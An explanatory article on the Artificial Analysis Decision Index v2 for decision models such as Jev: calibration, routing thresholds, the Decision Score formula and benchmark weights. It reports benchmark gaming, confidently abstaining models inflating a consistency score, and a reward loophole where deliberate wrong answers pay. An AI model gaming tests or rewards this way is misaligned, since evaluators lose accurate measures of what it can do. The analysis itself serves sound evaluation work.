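# Artificial Analysis Decision Index v2: how decision models are scored and ranked

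## What is a decision model, and why did it need its own benchmark?

A decision model is an AI model that picks an answer from a list supplied by its user and gives a probability for each option. It writes no text. Programmers build these models into software that must make small judgements thousands of times a day, such as whether an email is spam, which department should see a complaint, or whether a coding agent's proposed command is safe to run. The Artificial Analysis Decision Index is a benchmark, or standard test, that ranks these models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released version 2 on 8 November 2026, less than eight weeks after the launch of the model that started the category, and had version 2.1 on its leaderboard by 17 November. The index combines six tests and rewards well-judged confidence as well as correct answers.

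### A support ticket, answered twice

A customer of an online service tells its support desk that the third payout this week has failed with an error, two contractors expect their money by Friday, and the status page shows no fault. Before anyone reads the message, the company's software has to decide which team should handle it, whether it needs a reply today, and how upset the customer is. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records what happened when the decision model Jev and a language model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, received this ticket on 21 September 2026. The page is on a site that compares Jev with language models (models that generate text, like the ones behind chatbots).

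| Question | Options | Jev | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team? | billing, technical, account, sales | billing, 0.97 | "Billing", plus a short reason |
| Reply needed today? | yes, no | yes, 0.89 | "Yes", plus a short reason |
| How frustrated? | calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated, angry | frustrated, 0.66 | "Frustrated" |

The answers match, but their form differs. Gemini wrote a bulleted list, so a program that acts on it must first find the word "Billing" in the text, and must also handle different wording, such as "the payments people". Programmers call this step parsing. It is easier when the language model is told to fill in a fixed form, known as structured output, which is how Artificial Analysis tests language models in its index. Even then, the program gets an answer with no probability unless it requests one, and a probability that a language model writes down is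 only more generated text. As Hume (2026) points out in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, a model's chance of producing the words "90% confident" does not establish a 90% chance of being right.

Jev returns a number for each option. For a question like the first one, the numbers add up to 1, so the model has to assign all its probability to the listed options even if the right team is missing. Jevals therefore advises users to include an "other" option. The third question has ordered options, so Jev also returns an average position on the scale. With calm as 0 and angry as 3, the customer scored 2.34, which is the average if nearly all the probability not on "frustrated" is on "angry". A program can sort the day's tickets by that number.

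The index uses "confidence" to mean the probability a model gives its chosen answer. Jev's replies also have a confidence field, but it holds a different number, which isn't the chance that the answer is right. *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide, reproduces an example from the quick-start instructions of TypeSafe, the company that makes Jev. The option "technical" gets 0.840, "billing" 0.159 and "sales" 0.001, but the confidence field is 0.596.

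### Thresholds, routing and calibration

Confidence is useful because software can act on it. The user picks a threshold, say 0.9. The answer about which team should handle the ticket has a confidence of 0.97, so the software sends the message to billing without asking anyone. The answer about urgency has a confidence of 0.89, so the software passes that question to a person or to a stronger, more expensive model. Passing a question on like this is called routing.

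*The Thirty-Cent Judge* (2026), by a developer who writes as paddo, describes using Jev on 9,081 pairs of shop listings from paddo's price-comparison product. The two listings in a pair might show the same item, but nobody had time to check. Jev estimated the probability that each pair matched. The program recorded a match at 0.8 or above and a mismatch at 0.2 or below, and left the rest for people to review. This took about 13 minutes, cost 32 cents, and produced 1,952 matches and 4,443 mismatches, with 2,686 pairs left for review. Box, the document-storage company, does something similar with certificates of insurance and sends the lower-confidence ones to reviewers, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a Newsroom America report.

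Where to put the threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Hamel Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, noticed that many people keep the default of 0.50. In their invented example, a model looking for failures gives every real failure a score of 0.40 and every good case 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would sort the cases perfectly, but the default misses every failure.

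All of this assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, writes the condition as P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p, where p̂ is the probability the model gives to a statement and Y is 1 if the statement turns out true. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and always reports 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no use for deciding which answers to trust. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 1.0 is accurate but overconfident.

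Molas also points out that calibration depends on the data as well as the model, which matters for every test of these models. Two companies can define spam identically and receive very different mail. Jev gives the same email 0.7 at both, but 70% of such emails may be spam at the first company and far fewer at the second. No maker can rule this out in advance, because the maker has never seen the customer's data. Molas advises treating the outputs as scores and recalibrating them on one's own labelled examples.

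AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one, and quote the token price per million. For a language model, the customer pays for input tokens and, at a higher rate, for output tokens. A decision model generates no text, so the customer pays only for input. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens. One request that Jevals recorded, with four questions about a coding agent's proposed command, used 434 tokens and so cost about two thousandths of a cent.

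### Jev and the models that followed it

TypeSafe is a San Francisco company that had worked in secret for two years. *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026) reports that it launched Jev on 15 September 2026, though its own announcement is dated 14 September, and disclosed $40 million in seed funding. Its founder, Diogo Almeida, had earlier helped develop the methods at OpenAI that made language models good at following instructions. In the announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) asks why models that are so good at chat have automated so little. He blames their output, because software cannot easily use free text and a model that is right 95% of the time cannot take over a task unless it also signals when it is wrong.

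TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One model", after the fast, intuitive System 1 in Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The plainer name, "decision models", comes from its users. In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with the designer Maggie Appleton in preferring that name, and Artificial Analysis uses it.

Jev takes a "state", meaning the material to judge, and any number of questions that fit alongside it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* defines three types:

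- **Choice** picks one option from a list, which can hold up to 255. The question about the team is a Choice.
- **Score** places the material on a scale of two to ten ordered levels, each of which the user describes in words. The question about frustration is a Score.
- **Noul**, short for Bernoulli, the mathematician whose name attaches to yes-or-no probabilities, returns the probability that a statement is true. The question about urgency is a Noul.

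Jev answers each question independently. TypeSafe therefore tells users to break a large judgement into small ones and combine the results in their own code. To evaluate a startup pitch, for example, it suggests asking separately about market size, feasibility and differentiation, then weighting the three scores by formula.

In the announcement, Almeida claimed that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 329 seconds for leading language models, and that it is two orders of magnitude faster and more efficient at a similar level of intelligence. The advantage users see depends heavily on which language model they compare it with. Jev took 0.45 seconds on the support ticket, while Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds. The cheapest of the six language models that Jevals measured cost slightly less per decision than Jev.

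Imitations appeared within days. By 21 September Willison had noted Kev, a set of small models that a developer built on the freely available Qwen 3.5, and a first benchmark for "Jev-class" models. OpenAI then announced its Decisions API at its developer conference at the end of September and released it on 6 October. (An API is an interface through which one program calls another.) The Decisions API has the same three question types under slightly different names, and it also accepts images. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, gives its price as 10 cents per million input tokens, more than twice Jev's. The full release followed on 22 October, when OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) promised answers up to ten times faster than those from the underlying model, GPT-6 Luna, through OpenAI's ordinary interface.

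Perplexity, the AI search company, by contrast charges only 1 and 2 cents per million input tokens for its two Decider models, according to EconoTimes' *Perplexity Sets Input Fees for Two Decision Models at $0.01 and $0.02* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, released Clef, and Husain and Saha were testing one version by 20 October. Liquid AI, a developer of small models, released a family named d1.

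Liquid AI's second-generation model, *d1.2* (2026), already stretches the definition of a decision model. Announced on 16 November, it adds audio input and tasks in which the user supplies no list, such as reading the amount due off an invoice, marking all personal data in a note, or drawing a box around the signature on a scanned form. The model can still reply "not found", and it still copies or points to parts of the input instead of composing text.

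### What happens inside

TypeSafe has said little about how Jev works. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) notes that the company published neither a model card, which usually describes a model's training and limits, nor the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs, and here the reward is meant to favour probabilities that match how often the model is right. The research behind the method is not public.

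The most detailed outside account is Hume's, which is based on 10,000 calls to Jev and on measurements such as how response time changes with longer inputs. A language model reads the whole prompt, then writes its reply one token at a time, adding each token to the text before picking the next. Reading the prompt already gives it a rich internal representation of the text. In Hume's reconstruction, Jev stops at that point, and a small added function turns the representation directly into one number per option. Jev would process the input once, and each question would branch off from that shared reading without access to the other branches. Fifty questions about a long incident report would then not require processing the report fifty times. Hume calls the account speculative. The evidence is decent for the shared reading and the direct output of probabilities, and weakest for the guess that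 only part of the network is active for any given input.

Liquid AI has been more open, and its account is consistent with this description. On 8 October it released the weights of two d1 models. 杨 (2026), in *Liquid AI 发布 Open d1 系列*, an article for the Chinese outlet DoNews, describes how the company built the larger one, d1-3B, which has about three billion parameters. Liquid AI started with an existing model that reads images and generates text, and averaged that model's language part with another of its own models. It then trained several versions on different mixtures of data and merged them. The resulting model reads its input in a single pass and generates no tokens. Liquid AI reports that training on long inputs, shuffling the order of the answer options and removing shortcuts from the training data improved quality more than sophisticated techniques did.

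Sorting text into categories is an old task, and sceptics called Jev a classifier with good publicity. But a decision model, unlike older classifiers, does not need labelled examples from the user. To sort support tickets with a classifier built on Google's BERT model, for example, a company first collects thousands of tickets that people have already sorted, and it has to retrain the classifier when it adds a team. With a decision model, the company describes each team in a sentence and can change the descriptions with any request. The trained classifier is still faster, by Jevals' comparison, and it is trained on the company's own data, which a decision model is not.

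Unlike language models, decision models do not reason step by step or explain their answers. Botmonster Tech notes that TypeSafe's own documentation rules out using Jev for counting, comparing dates and arithmetic. Willison observes that a language model's explanation may be unreliable, but Jev gives none, so nobody can tell which words made it mark a message as spam. He hopes nobody will use it to rank job applicants, and concludes that testing matters even more for decision models than for language models.

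### The complaint about Jev's launch tests

Anyone can check TypeSafe's speed and price claims by timing a call or reading the price list, though Almeida concedes that the company cannot prove its prices are unsubsidized. The claim that Jev "can't hallucinate" is true in the narrow sense that the model can only return an option the user defined, but it can still return the wrong one. If Jev had sent the payout ticket to sales, for example, it would have returned a valid option without helping the customer.

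Jev's accuracy is harder to establish, and the launch evidence for it was weak. TypeSafe's most quoted figures, 193 times faster and 444 times cheaper than leading language models, came from its own tests. According to paddo, who cites a report in the Cherry Creek News, those tests scored how closely Jev agreed with the average of two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and did not check any answer against the truth. Agreement with two strong models is some evidence of quality, and it is easy to collect because nobody has to label anything. But it can't show that a model is more accurate than the reference models. If both of them send the payout ticket to the technical team when it belongs with billing, a model that copies them scores a point and a model that correctly chooses billing loses one.

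Such a test also cannot establish calibration, because it compares Jev's 0.97 with the chance that two other models would give the same answer. The usual evidence is a calibration curve, which groups answers by stated confidence and plots the share that are right in each group. TypeSafe had published no such curve when paddo wrote, four days after the launch. The announcement defines calibrated as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is a weaker property than the one Molas defines. A model that is right 70% of the time at 0.9 confidence and 50% of the time at 0.7 would meet the announcement's definition, but it would mislead anyone who set a threshold based on its confidence. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found a milder form of this pattern in Jev, whose answers were right 97.5% of the time at a confidence of 1.0 but only 44% of the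 time between 0.6 and 0.7.

Users can check these things themselves, but they need more labelled data than most have. paddo read 50 of Jev's verdicts and agreed with 48, but pointed out that 50 rows are too few to show whether a score of 0.85 means an 85% chance of being right. A buyer choosing between Jev, Decider, d1, Clef and OpenAI's service would have to repeat the check for each. Ordinary benchmarks only partly help, because most of them count only correct answers. They give a correct answer at 0.55 the same mark as one at 0.99, though software with a threshold of 0.9 would act only on the second.

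Artificial Analysis set out to fill this gap. The company publishes comparisons of AI models and runs all the Decision Index tests itself, so every model is tested on the same questions and no maker reports its own score. Its leaderboard shows accuracy, calibration, cost and time alongside the overall score. The charts for version 2.1 list thirteen makers, including Microsoft and Google. The makers still have some influence on the index, since one of its six tests, with 15% of the weight, builds on a benchmark that TypeSafe designed.

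## What did version 2 change?

Version 1 of the Decision Index was a plain average of four tests. AA-Omniscience-Decision and HLE-MultiChoice use hard questions to test knowledge and reasoning. NVIDIA's When2Call tests whether a model can tell when to use a software tool, and WildGuardTest tests whether it can recognise harmful messages. For version 2, Artificial Analysis dropped WildGuardTest, cut the weights of the other three tests, and added three new ones that make up 60% of the score. It also changed how it marks answers.

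| Test | What the model has to do | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | Spot harmful prompts and responses | 25% | none |
| When2Call | Judge when to call a tool | 25% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | Answer knowledge questions, or say it does not know | 25% | 15% (as v1.1) |
| HLE-MultiChoice | Answer very hard exam questions | 25% | 15% (as v1.1) |
| AA-Paperclip | Answer 15 questions about a document, all correctly | none | 30% |
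| EvalSafe-O*NET-AA | Make judgements about workplace documents | none | 15% |
| AA-Symmetry | Give the same answer when the question changes form | none | 15% |

Version 2 gives more weight to office work. Version 1 had no test of documents, while AA-Paperclip and EvalSafe-O*NET-AA together make up 45% of version 2. The combined weight of the two tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 50% to 30%.

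### Usefulness and gaming

In its announcement of 8 November, *Introducing the Artificial Analysis Decision Index v2*, Artificial Analysis (2026) says it aims to "better reflect real-world utility" and to "guard against benchmark gaming". Gaming means raising a model's score without making the model more useful. The simplest way is to train the model on the test's questions and answers. This can happen by accident, because AI companies train their models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are public. A company can also tune a model to a quirk of the test, such as the exact wording of its "I don't know" option.

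The announcement does not say which aim each change serves, but most are easy to match. The new marking rule, the Decision Score, serves usefulness because it accounts for the model's confidence, which users' thresholds rely on. A right answer scores more than 50 points out of 100 and a wrong one fewer than 50, and the model's confidence determines how far the score is from 50. EvalSafe-O*NET-AA also serves usefulness, because its questions resemble decisions people make at work. It does less for the other aim, since it builds on TypeSafe's own benchmark.

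The revised "I don't know" options mainly guard against gaming. AA-Omniscience-Decision already had such an option in version 1, and version 2 words it in ten different ways so that a model gains nothing by learning one phrase. HLE-MultiChoice had no such option, so a model always had to pick an answer. Version 2 adds one, in the same ten wordings. Being able to decline is also useful in practice, because a support desk would rather have a ticket marked "unsure" than one sent to a random team.

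AA-Paperclip and AA-Symmetry serve both aims. AA-Paperclip contains the kinds of documents that companies process every day, such as receipts and résumés. Artificial Analysis keeps these documents private, which raised the private share of the index from 25% to 45%. AA-Symmetry reorders the options, swaps their labels or negates the question. Two programmers who list the same support teams in different orders should get the same answer. Reordering should also expose a model that has memorised the position of the right answer.

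Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis had made similar changes to the Intelligence Index, its ranking of language models. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.2* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the company removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because models had saturated it. It also added AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects with private questions, and gave more weight to private tests. The company had delayed changes while several major models came out, to keep the index stable, but then decided that progress was too fast to wait for the next full version. The Decision Index has the same trade-off, because each update keeps it relevant but makes older scores harder to use.

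### Why WildGuardTest went

Researchers led by the Allen Institute for AI published WildGuardTest in 2024. It contains requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, and human annotators labeled each as harmful or not. Some requests are blunt, while others are jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in a story or role-play to get past a chatbot's safeguards. A model that does well on the test could serve as a moderation filter, which checks messages before they reach a chatbot and replies before they reach the user.

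Artificial Analysis removed the test because of "high saturation" but did not give scores. A test is saturated when most models do so well on it that it no longer separates them. The few remaining errors may then come as much from doubtful labels as from weak models. For example, if every model on a leaderboard scored between 88 and 91 on a test that made up 25% of the index, the test would separate the best model from the worst by only 0.75 index points.

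The new document test, AA-Paperclip, could have had the same problem. Nace AI's decision model Drex Max v1.1 gets 97% of the individual answers right, and the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max) gets 99%, so scoring each answer separately would barely distinguish them. But Artificial Analysis counts a document as correct only if all 15 answers are right. This widens the gap to 29 percentage points, with Drex Max passing 63% of documents and Haiku 92%.

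Artificial Analysis did not replace WildGuardTest with a harder moderation test, so none of the six tests in version 2 measures moderation, which made up a quarter of the version 1 score. This is a loss, because checking messages and proposed actions for harm is a natural job for a fast, cheap model. Companies choosing a moderation filter can no longer use the index to compare how well models do that job. Saturation on one public test also does not show that models have mastered moderation, since the abuse on a gaming forum looks different from the requests that researchers collected in 2024.

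### How six scores become one

The index is a weighted average. Each test produces a score from 0 to 100, which is the Decision Score for five of the tests and the Symmetry Score for AA-Symmetry. The company multiplies each score by the test's weight and adds up the results. For an invented model, the sum looks like this:

| Test | Score | Weight | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Paperclip | 72 | 0.30 | 21.6 |
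| EvalSafe-O*NET-AA | 80 | 0.15 | 12.0 |
| When2Call | 84 | 0.10 | 8.4 |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision v1.1 | 64 | 0.15 | 9.6 |
| HLE-MultiChoice v1.1 | 60 | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| AA-Symmetry | 82 | 0.15 | 12.3 |
| **Index** | | | **72.9** |

The leaderboard would show 73. A 10-point gain on AA-Paperclip would raise the index by 3 points, while the same gain on When2Call would raise it by only 1, so a maker who wants to climb the ranking has a strong reason to work on documents.

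A result from December shows the effect of the weights. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) reports that the company Subquadratic raised its decision model's score from 73 to 77 with one update. The model gained 11 points on AA-Symmetry, which added 1.65 points to the index score, and 6 on AA-Paperclip, which added 1.8. Those two tests account for nearly all of the four-point rise.

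### Three versions in a few weeks

Version 1 was in use only briefly. It cannot be much older than the category it ranked, which began with Jev in mid-September, and it was on Artificial Analysis' home page by 5 November. The German edition of that page, *Unabhängige Analyse von KI*, has a log of new articles and method changes going back to 26 October. The log doesn't list the launch of a decision index, so version 1 probably came out before then.

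Liquid AI cited a version 2.1 score when it released d1.2 on 16 November, so version 2.1 came out within eight days of version 2. It was still current on 7 December. It has the same six tests and weights as version 2. The only difference in Artificial Analysis's table of tests is that AA-Symmetry has become AA-Symmetry v1.1.

The leaderboard has no explanation for that revision, but the launch results suggest it may have been meant to reward abstention less. At launch, Mammoth 27B, a decision model from Base Labs, led the original AA-Symmetry with 96. Artificial Analysis attributed the high scores of Base Labs' models to how often they chose "I don't know", with high confidence, however the question was put. A model that always abstains this way would get a high score for consistency without deciding anything. On 7 December, the highest score on v1.1 was 92, from Snap 1.3.

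### Why scores from different versions do not compare

Scores can be meaningfully compared only with others from the same version. Suppose the invented model above had the same results in version 1 on the three tests that both versions share, and scored 90 on WildGuardTest. Its version 1 index would be the average of 64, 60, 84 and 90, which is 74.5. Its version 2 index would be 1.6 points lower, even though the model had not changed.

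The order of two models can also change. A second model that scored 6 points higher than the first on both AA-Omniscience-Decision and HLE-MultiChoice, and the same on the other two tests in version 1, would lead by 3 points in that version. If it also scored 20 points lower on AA-Paperclip and matched the first model on the remaining tests, it would trail by 4.2 points in version 2. Neither ranking would be wrong, because version 1 rewards knowledge and version 2 rewards careful reading of documents.

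This example keeps the marking constant, but version 2 also changed the marking, which has a larger effect. At the launch of version 2, Drex Max v1.1 and Fastino Labs' GLiDE v1.2 both scored 73 on the index. On the headline metrics, which cover the same six tests but ignore confidence, GLiDE scored 60 and Drex Max 58. The marking therefore changes the scores by 13 to 15 points for the same models on the same questions. It also changes their order, because Drex Max is narrowly ahead on the index despite its lower accuracy. Someone who saw one model score 60 in October and another score 73 in November could easily mistake the change in marking for an improvement in performance.

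There is no simple way to convert old scores to version 2 scores. The tests that kept their names have changed slightly, since a model can now decline a question in HLE-MultiChoice that it previously had to guess. The announcement also doesn't give any model's score under both versions, which would have allowed a rough conversion.

Cost figures also depend on the version. The index's Cost per 1M Tasks is an average across the tests, weighted the same way as the score, so AA-Paperclip has a 30% weight. A single AA-Paperclip task takes about 9,000 input tokens with Drex Max and about 63,000 with GLiDE, which charges for the document again with every question. A different mix of tests would change both models' average costs and the gap between them.

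The break between versions 2 and 2.1 is much smaller, because only AA-Symmetry appears to have changed and it has 15% of the weight. If the revision lowered a model's Symmetry Score by 4 points, its index score would fall by 0.6. A difference that small still matters at the top of the ranking, where the three leading decision models were within one point of each other when version 2 launched.

For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max), a strong language model, scored 77 on version 2. A month later Snap 1.3, a decision model that is far faster and cheaper, scored 77 on version 2.1. The two are probably close, but we would need scores for both on the same version to establish a tie.

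*Indexes*, Artificial Analysis' list of its rankings, includes a Progress Index that puts language models released years apart on one scale. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. This makes it possible to compare people who took different exams, as long as the exams overlap enough. The list has no equivalent for decision models, so comparisons over time have to stay within one version. For example, Liquid AI claims that d1.2-ultra scored 75 on version 2.1, two points more than the previous best decision model on that version.

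## How does the Decision Score combine correctness and confidence?

The Decision Score for a question depends on whether the chosen answer is right and on p, the probability that the model gave it. Artificial Analysis defines the score as

score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term is the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Suppose a model sends a support ticket to billing with a confidence of 0.9. If billing is right, the gap is 0.1, its square is 0.01, and the score is 50 × 1.99 = 99.5. If the ticket belonged with the technical team, the gap is 0.9, its square is 0.81, and the score is 50 × 0.19 = 9.5.

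| Confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 99.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 92 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 75.5 | 45.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |

Higher confidence raises the score for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one, but by different amounts. Raising confidence from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 7.5 points if the answer is right and subtracts 22.5 if it is wrong, so it improves the expected score only when the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right.

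Over a whole test, the average of c is the accuracy, and the average of (p − c)² is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. A test's Decision Score is therefore 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score).

### One payoff for every threshold

The formula follows from how people use decision models. Suppose a support desk saves 10 cents of a clerk's time when a model assigns a ticket correctly, and loses 90 cents when the model assigns it wrongly, because the wrong team reads the ticket and sends it back. If an answer has a chance q of being right, acting on it saves 10q − 90(1 − q) cents on average. This is positive only when q is above 0.9, so the desk should use 0.9 as its threshold and leave less certain tickets to the clerk.

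Other users have different gains and losses. In general, if a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, acting earns q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t = q − t on average. Routing earns 0 because it is what the user would otherwise have done, so the user should act when q is greater than the threshold t. In 1970, C. K. Chow proved a rule of this kind for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to answer. They should decline when the probability of their most likely answer is below a threshold that depends on the gains and losses.

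Artificial Analysis does not know its readers' costs, so it averages the payoff over every threshold from 0 to 1. Software acts on an answer with confidence p at all thresholds below p, and routes it at all thresholds above p. The average payoff is therefore an integral from 0 to p:

- for a right answer, ∫₀ᵖ (1 − t) dt = p − p²/2
- for a wrong answer, ∫₀ᵖ (−t) dt = −p²/2

These payoffs lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying by 100 and adding 50 puts them on a scale from 0 to 100, giving 50 + 100p − 50p² for a right answer and 50 − 50p² for a wrong one. The original formula gives the same values when c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

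Routing everything therefore scores 50. If a model averages less than 50 on a test, its users would be worse off, on average across all thresholds, than if they had never acted on its answers.

The derivation also explains why accuracy and the Brier score have equal weight. A user who knew which of the model's answers were right and acted only on those would earn 1 − t for each, or 0.5 averaged over all thresholds, so their average payoff would be half the accuracy. Real users have only the model's confidence to go on, and their average payoff is lower by exactly half the Brier score.

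In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) proved that a yes/no model's Brier score, which is its mean squared error, equals its users' average loss if each user sets the threshold to match their costs and all cost ratios are equally likely. They trace a similar result to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who studied how people decide whether to protect themselves against bad weather.

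### Why the true chance is the best confidence to report

Suppose an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model reports p. With probability q the score is 50(1 + 2p − p²), and otherwise it is 50(1 − p²). The average is

50 × (1 + 2qp − p²) = 50 × (1 + q² − (p − q)²)

Only the last term depends on the reported confidence, and it is smallest when p equals q. A model therefore gets its highest average score, 50(1 + q²), by reporting the true chance. An error of 0.1 in either direction lowers that average by half a point, and an error of 0.3 lowers it by 4.5 points.

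Thresholds give the same result. If the model overstates its confidence, software acts at thresholds between q and p, where acting loses money on average. If the model understates its confidence, software routes questions that would have been profitable to answer.

Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if nobody can improve their expected score by reporting something other than the true probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of an email with a 70% chance of being spam. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25. If the model answers "spam", the expected Decision Score is 74.5 for a report of 0.7 and 72.5 for the other two. Accuracy is not a proper score, because it would be 70% whether the model reported 0.7 or 0.9.

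The Decision Score must also reward choosing the best answer. A Brier score alone doesn't, because a model could choose an option it knew to be wrong, report a confidence of 0, and have no squared error. With the accuracy term included, this strategy earns 50 points, while an answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of 50(1 + q²) if the model reports q as its confidence. The most likely option therefore always has the highest expected score.

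*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves both properties for c − (p − c)², the Decision Score before shifting and scaling, and uses it as a reward for training language models. The paper also shows that log loss, another proper score, cannot simply replace the squared error. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0, has a log loss of 0 and earns 0 in total. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.5, earns 0.5 for correctness on average but has a log loss of 0.69, for an average total of −0.19. A model trained with this reward would therefore earn more by deliberately giving the wrong answer.

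Such exploits may be rare in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues tried rewards with this kind of loophole and reported no concrete evidence that models exploited it on practical datasets.

### What a guesser scores

A model that guesses at random can still average more than 50 if its reported confidence matches its chance of being right. On a yes/no question, a guess with a confidence of 0.5 scores 87.5 when right and 37.5 when wrong, for an average of 62.5. With four options and a confidence of 0.25, the average is about 53.

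| Chance of being right | Average score with that confidence |
|---|---|
| 25% | 53.1 |
| 50% | 62.5 |
| 68% | 73.1 |
| 80% | 82.0 |
| 90% | 90.5 |
| 100% | 100 |

On a test made up of yes/no questions, where a guesser scores 62.5, a score of 73 would therefore be only 28% of the way from guessing to perfection. With four options per question, it would be 42% of the way. As *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains, a skill score would remove this difficulty by setting a naive baseline to 0 and a perfect model to 100. The index has no single baseline, because a guesser's score varies between its tests. On AA-Paperclip, a guesser has almost no chance of getting all 15 answers about a document right, so it would score almost exactly 50 if its confidence reflected this.

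For a calibrated model, the same increase in the chance of being right also adds more points when that chance is already high. Going from 20% to 30% adds 2.5 points, while going from 80% to 90% adds 8.5.

A guesser that always reports a confidence of 1.0 loses its advantage. It gets 100 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, so its score equals its accuracy, which is 50 on yes/no questions. A model with accuracy A that always reports A beats an equally accurate model that always reports 1.0 by 50(1 − A)² points. The gap is 12.5 points at 50% accuracy but only 0.5 at 90%, so calibration affects scores much more on hard tests than on easy ones.

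Calibration alone is not enough for a high score. Suppose two calibrated models are both right 75% of the time. The first always reports 0.75 and scores 78.1. The second reports 1.0 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half, and scores 81.3. Users can tell from the second model's confidence which half of its answers to trust. Roitman calls this property sharpness. Any strictly proper score reflects both calibration and sharpness.

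### Clef, Celeris and two models at 73

In the launch results for AA-Paperclip, two models had the same Decision Score but different accuracy. Cloudflare's Clef got all 15 answers right on 36% of documents, and Celeris-1.1 Decision did so on 24%. Their Brier scores were 0.27 and 0.15, respectively.

- Clef: 50 × (1 + 0.36 − 0.27) = 54.5
- Celeris-1.1 Decision: 50 × (1 + 0.24 − 0.15) = 54.5

Artificial Analysis attributes the tie to Celeris's better calibration. The size of the effect can be seen by comparing each model's score with what it would have scored by reporting the same confidence for every document, which gives no information about which documents it got right. If Clef had always reported 0.36, its Brier score would have been 0.23 and its Decision Score 56.5, so its actual confidence lowered its Decision Score by two points. Celeris would have scored 52.9 with a constant 0.24, so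 its actual confidence raised its score by 1.6 points.

Although the two models tie, one can suit a particular user better than the other. A user who acts on every answer is better off with Clef, which handles 12 more documents per hundred correctly. Since the average payoffs over all thresholds are equal, Celeris must do better at some of the higher thresholds. The published figures don't show at which threshold Celeris overtakes Clef.

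For these documents, p is the product of the model's 15 answer probabilities, so small errors in confidence compound. A model that is right on 97% of answers, with independent mistakes, gets a whole document right 63% of the time. If it assigns 0.99 to each answer, the product is 0.86, and this overconfidence lowers its score by about 2.6 points. Multiplying also assumes that mistakes are independent. If a blurred receipt tends to cause several mistakes at once, the product will be too low even when the individual probabilities are calibrated.

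Confidence also explains why Drex Max v1.1 ranks narrowly ahead of GLiDE v1.2, with both scoring 73, even though GLiDE leads by two points on the headline metrics. Two percentage points of accuracy add only one point to the Decision Score, so a Brier score 0.02 lower is enough to offset them. This explanation is approximate because the Symmetry Score has a different formula.

The same arithmetic fits December's leading decision model, Snap 1.3. Artificial Analysis reports that its headline metrics rose from Snap 1.2's 59 to 64, while its Brier score fell from 0.17 to 0.14. Half of the 5-point rise is 2.5 points, and half of the 0.03 fall, counted as 3 points, is 1.5 points, matching the four-point rise in its index score. Snap 1.3 and d1.3-ultra both score 64 on the headline metrics, but Snap 1.3 is one point ahead on the index.

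### Training a model on the same formula

Developers usually train language models to reason by giving them a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a small decision model, explains that a model that outputs probabilities maximizes its expected reward under this scheme by putting all its probability on one option, however uncertain the answer is.

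Damani and colleagues tested the alternative on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. They trained one copy with the ordinary reward and another with the reward that includes squared error. The training questions, drawn from the HotpotQA dataset, required the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of these paragraphs to make certain questions hard or impossible to answer. The first two columns of figures below show their reported results on HotpotQA, and the last column applies the Decision Score formula to those results.

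| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | Decision Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 43 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 63 |
| Reward with squared error | 62.1% | 0.21 | 71 |

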